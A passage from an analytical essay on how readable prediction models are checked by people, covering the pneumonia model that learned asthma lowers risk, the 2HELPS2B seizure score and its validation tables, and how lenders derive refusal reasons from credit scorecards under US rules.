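A comparison group should see the same records and probabilities without the rules, because an investor may spot a false fact on her own. If that group caught 40% of the faults and the group with the rules caught 60%, the developer would need about 97 independent judgements of faulty cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several judgements by one expert aren't independent, so a study that used them would need more. The developer should also report each kind of fault separately, since the apartment experiments suggest that people may check every listed factor correctly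 and still overlook one missing from the list.

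## Case reports of readable models in use

Unlike researchers who plant faults in an experiment, doctors and lenders who work with a real model don't know how many faults it has. A case report can therefore show that someone caught an error, but not how many errors got through. Three well-known cases are a pneumonia model, a seizure score and credit scorecards. None used features proposed by an LLM. People compiled the inputs, and people or statistical algorithms selected among them. Mahesh, Griffin, Feng and their colleagues use LLM-proposed rules, but they tested their systems on past cases, so their studies don't show what an investor or a doctor would do with a prediction.

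### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

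Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls asking the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. They said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, perhaps even intensive care, and this treatment had lowered their risk below average. In *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

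The team decided not to use the neural networks, which had learned that asthma lowers risk. The team could have fixed that problem, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women, like asthma patients, had received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but a person could change the asthma weight to zero or to a positive number.

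The researchers caught this error by reading a rule and asking whether its direction made sense. Of the four checks, this is closest to checking a weight, although only the sign mattered, not the size. The feature was clear and relevant, and nobody disputed which patients had asthma. Noticing the problem didn't take medical expertise. Caruana points out that people without medical training would question the rule too. But the researchers needed the doctors to identify treatment as the missing factor.

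The data couldn't have shown this, because none of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later analysed records the care patients received after admission. Testing on held-back patients wouldn't have helped, because those with asthma had received the same care, so a negative weight predicts their deaths well. To measure the risk without that care, researchers would have to withhold it from some patients, which would be unethical. These data can't validate a corrected weight either, so someone who changes it to +0.5 has to choose that number by judgement, and the model's test score will probably fall.

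Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model, with its original weight, as good for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the usual care, but not for treatment decisions. An expert therefore needs to know what decision the model will inform before approving a weight.

### What the first reading missed

Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. Each of its 56 terms is a graph of how one feature, or a pair of features, changes the log-odds. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause. The 1990s project hadn't recognised either pattern. Its members may have overlooked them, or the rule learner may not have turned them into rules.

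These patterns all stand out because their signs are surprising. Suppose that a disease raises the log-odds of death by 1.2 under ordinary care, and that patients who have it receive extra care that lowers the log-odds by 1.5. The model gives the disease a weight of −0.3, and a doctor objects. But if the extra care lowers the log-odds by only 0.9, the weight is +0.3. The doctor expects a positive sign, so she has no reason to question the weight, even though it is only a quarter of the 1.2 needed for deciding whom to send home.

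The graphs also showed a fault in the records. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. A zero meant either that the patient's heart rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A yes/no rule such as "heart rate below 40" would have hidden this problem. The rule would have been true of nearly every patient with a normal pulse, but a reader would have seen only its name and weight.

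Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict hospital readmissions, but that model has more than 4,000 terms, and they examined only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%. Her top six terms were drugs, several of them for cancer, and their contributions add up to 1.54. The researchers write that these terms triple the odds, but a contribution of 1.54 multiplies the odds by exp(1.54), or about 4.7. Getting from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9 in the log-odds, so the six terms account for less than a third of it. A doctor could confirm that the patient had received all six drugs and still not have seen the terms behind most of the increase.

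### A score for the risk of seizures

Seizures in critically ill patients often have no outward signs, so doctors look for them with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and hospitals want to know which patients can safely stop. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) developed a seizure risk score called 2HELPS2B from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*).

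The researchers chose 24 candidate variables that were common enough in the data and had known links to seizures. They then used RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's algorithm for building point scores, to search for the best logistic regression with at most six variables and whole-number weights between −10 and 10.

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second (2 Hz) | 1 |
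| E | Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| L | Any of three patterns: periodic discharges on one side, slow rhythmic waves on one side, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features (extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern) | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may be seizure activity | 2 |

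The published risks match the formula $p = \sigma(\text{points} - 3)$, so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. The simpler score was nearly as accurate as a logistic regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights, with an AUC of 0.819 compared to 0.837.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals, five of which were not part of the first study.

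| Points | Predicted risk | Had seizures, first study | Had seizures, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or more | 84% | 93% |

The average error was 4.0%, within the researchers' limit of 5%. Doctors had ordered EEG monitoring for all the new patients, and nearly half of the patients came from one hospital, so the results may not apply to other patients at risk.

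The score can guide how long monitoring should last. For patients who have no seizure in the first hour, the 2020 study recommends stopping monitoring if the score is zero, monitoring for 12 hours in total if it is one, and monitoring for at least 24 hours if it is two or more. It estimates that this schedule would miss a seizure in 3–4% of the patients in each group over the next three days.

At the University of Texas Medical Branch, EEG specialists include the score in their reports. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes how this helps doctors who aren't epilepsy specialists decide how long to monitor patients. In an interview with VJNeurology, Clio Rubinos of the University of North Carolina reported that using the score reduced monitoring of low-risk patients without compromising seizure detection. The effect on detection is hard to verify because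 seizures without outward signs go unnoticed once recording stops. Cleveland Clinic's *Continuous EEG in Critically Ill Patients* (2022) describes a study whose results suggested longer monitoring, with a standard of 36 hours adjusted for risk factors.

### Testing a score and reading it

In the tests on new patients, those with more points had more seizures, at roughly the predicted rates, but this didn't show that each finding deserves its points. In the first study, seizures occurred in 44% of patients with periodic discharges on one side, compared with 28% of those with either of the other two patterns that earn the same point. Struck and colleagues write that they combined variables with similar risks. A specialist who read the table might reasonably want to separate these three patterns, even though the score is well calibrated overall.

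A careful reader can also find a change in the definition that the calibration table can't show. The 2017 study gives a point for any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz. The 2020 study excludes one of these patterns, generalized rhythmic delta activity (slow, regular waves on both sides of the brain). MDCalc's online *2HELPS2B Score* calculator uses the broader definition. A patient whose only finding is this pattern at 2.5 Hz therefore gets one point from the calculator, which means 12 hours of monitoring, but zero points under the 2020 definition, which means one hour.

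Simple scores are also easy to misapply. The abstract of the Texas study describes patients with two points or fewer as low-risk, but the 2020 study puts patients with two points in the high-risk group. The abstract may contain a misprint, but a hospital that followed it would shorten monitoring for patients with two points, whose predicted risk is 27%.

Reading the score is much less useful for judging the size of a risk. Struck and colleagues say the score has "good face validity" because it uses established risk factors. But they had chosen the candidate factors partly for their known links to seizures, so specialists were bound to find them sensible. Specialists would still have needed patient data to know whether two points meant a risk of 27% or 50%.

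### Reasons for refusing credit

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as her payment history, and the lender approves her if the total is high enough. Lenders' analysts traditionally choose which facts to score, often with statistical methods. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons for the refusal. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress wanted people to learn, for example, that a lender had refused them because they had recently changed jobs.

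The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, according to the regulation as quoted on BankersOnline. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually scored. It suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

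To find the reasons, a lender can't simply list the contributions to the applicant's score. Suppose a scorecard has three favourable rules and none of them holds for the applicant. All three contributions are zero, so the list would be empty. The lender has to compare her with someone else. The CFPB accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those whose totals were at or slightly above the minimum for approval. For each rule, the shortfall is

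$$w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - x_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of the reference group for whom the rule holds. This is the earlier Shapley formula with its sign reversed and a choice of reference group. Here are invented figures for the refused applicant:

| Rule that doesn't hold for her | Weight | Share of all applicants | Shortfall | Share of those just above the minimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
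| No missed payment in two years | 0.8 | 60% | 0.48 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Under 40% of available credit used | 0.7 | 50% | 0.35 | 40% | 0.28 |
| At least three years at the same address | 0.6 | 70% | 0.42 | 90% | 0.54 |

The applicant's main problem is missed payments when she is compared with all applicants, but it is the short time at her address when she is compared with applicants who barely passed, even though that rule has the smallest weight. Both answers are arithmetically correct, and the CFPB accepts both methods. A lender with three rules could list every factor in the notice, but with ten rules, like those in the HELOC rubric, the choice of reference group can determine whether a factor appears.

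The applicant can check whether the stated facts are true, and she may well know better than the lender how long she has lived at her address. She can't check the weights, because the notice doesn't include them. The lender may even write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short. If a factor such as the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The notice must therefore describe the scoring system accurately, but it doesn't have to show that the factors are sensible. Accuracy could be a problem for a lender that uses an evaluator LLM. If the LLM answered "unstable employment" because of something else in the file, a notice that named employment might not describe what the lender had considered.

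The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, and the duty to give reasons isn't among them. The most relevant change removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking criterion unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but the Fair Housing Act still allows such claims for loans secured by homes, as Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* explains. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the changes on October 29. For now, someone reviewing a credit rule for discrimination has to know both the rule's content and the kind of loan it applies to.

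### Errors that nobody counts

Caruana could report the asthma case only because the researchers questioned the rule. Similarly, a hospital that tries the score and abandons it has less reason to publish than one that successfully shortens monitoring. Published cases therefore probably overstate how effective reading a model is, by an unknown amount.

In lending, applicants report only the errors that count against them. A refused applicant receives reasons and will object if a fact is wrong, but an approved applicant receives none, so nothing prompts her to report an error in her favour.

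Developers could estimate how many faults experts miss by having two of them read the same model separately. Suppose the first finds six faults and the second finds five, three of which are the same. The second expert found half of the faults that the first found. If she also found half of all the faults, there are ten, including two that neither expert found. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both experts tend to miss the same faults, which is likely when a misleading weight has the sign that everyone expects. The two readings of the pneumonia data can't be used this way, because Caruana and colleagues already knew about asthma when they began the second one.
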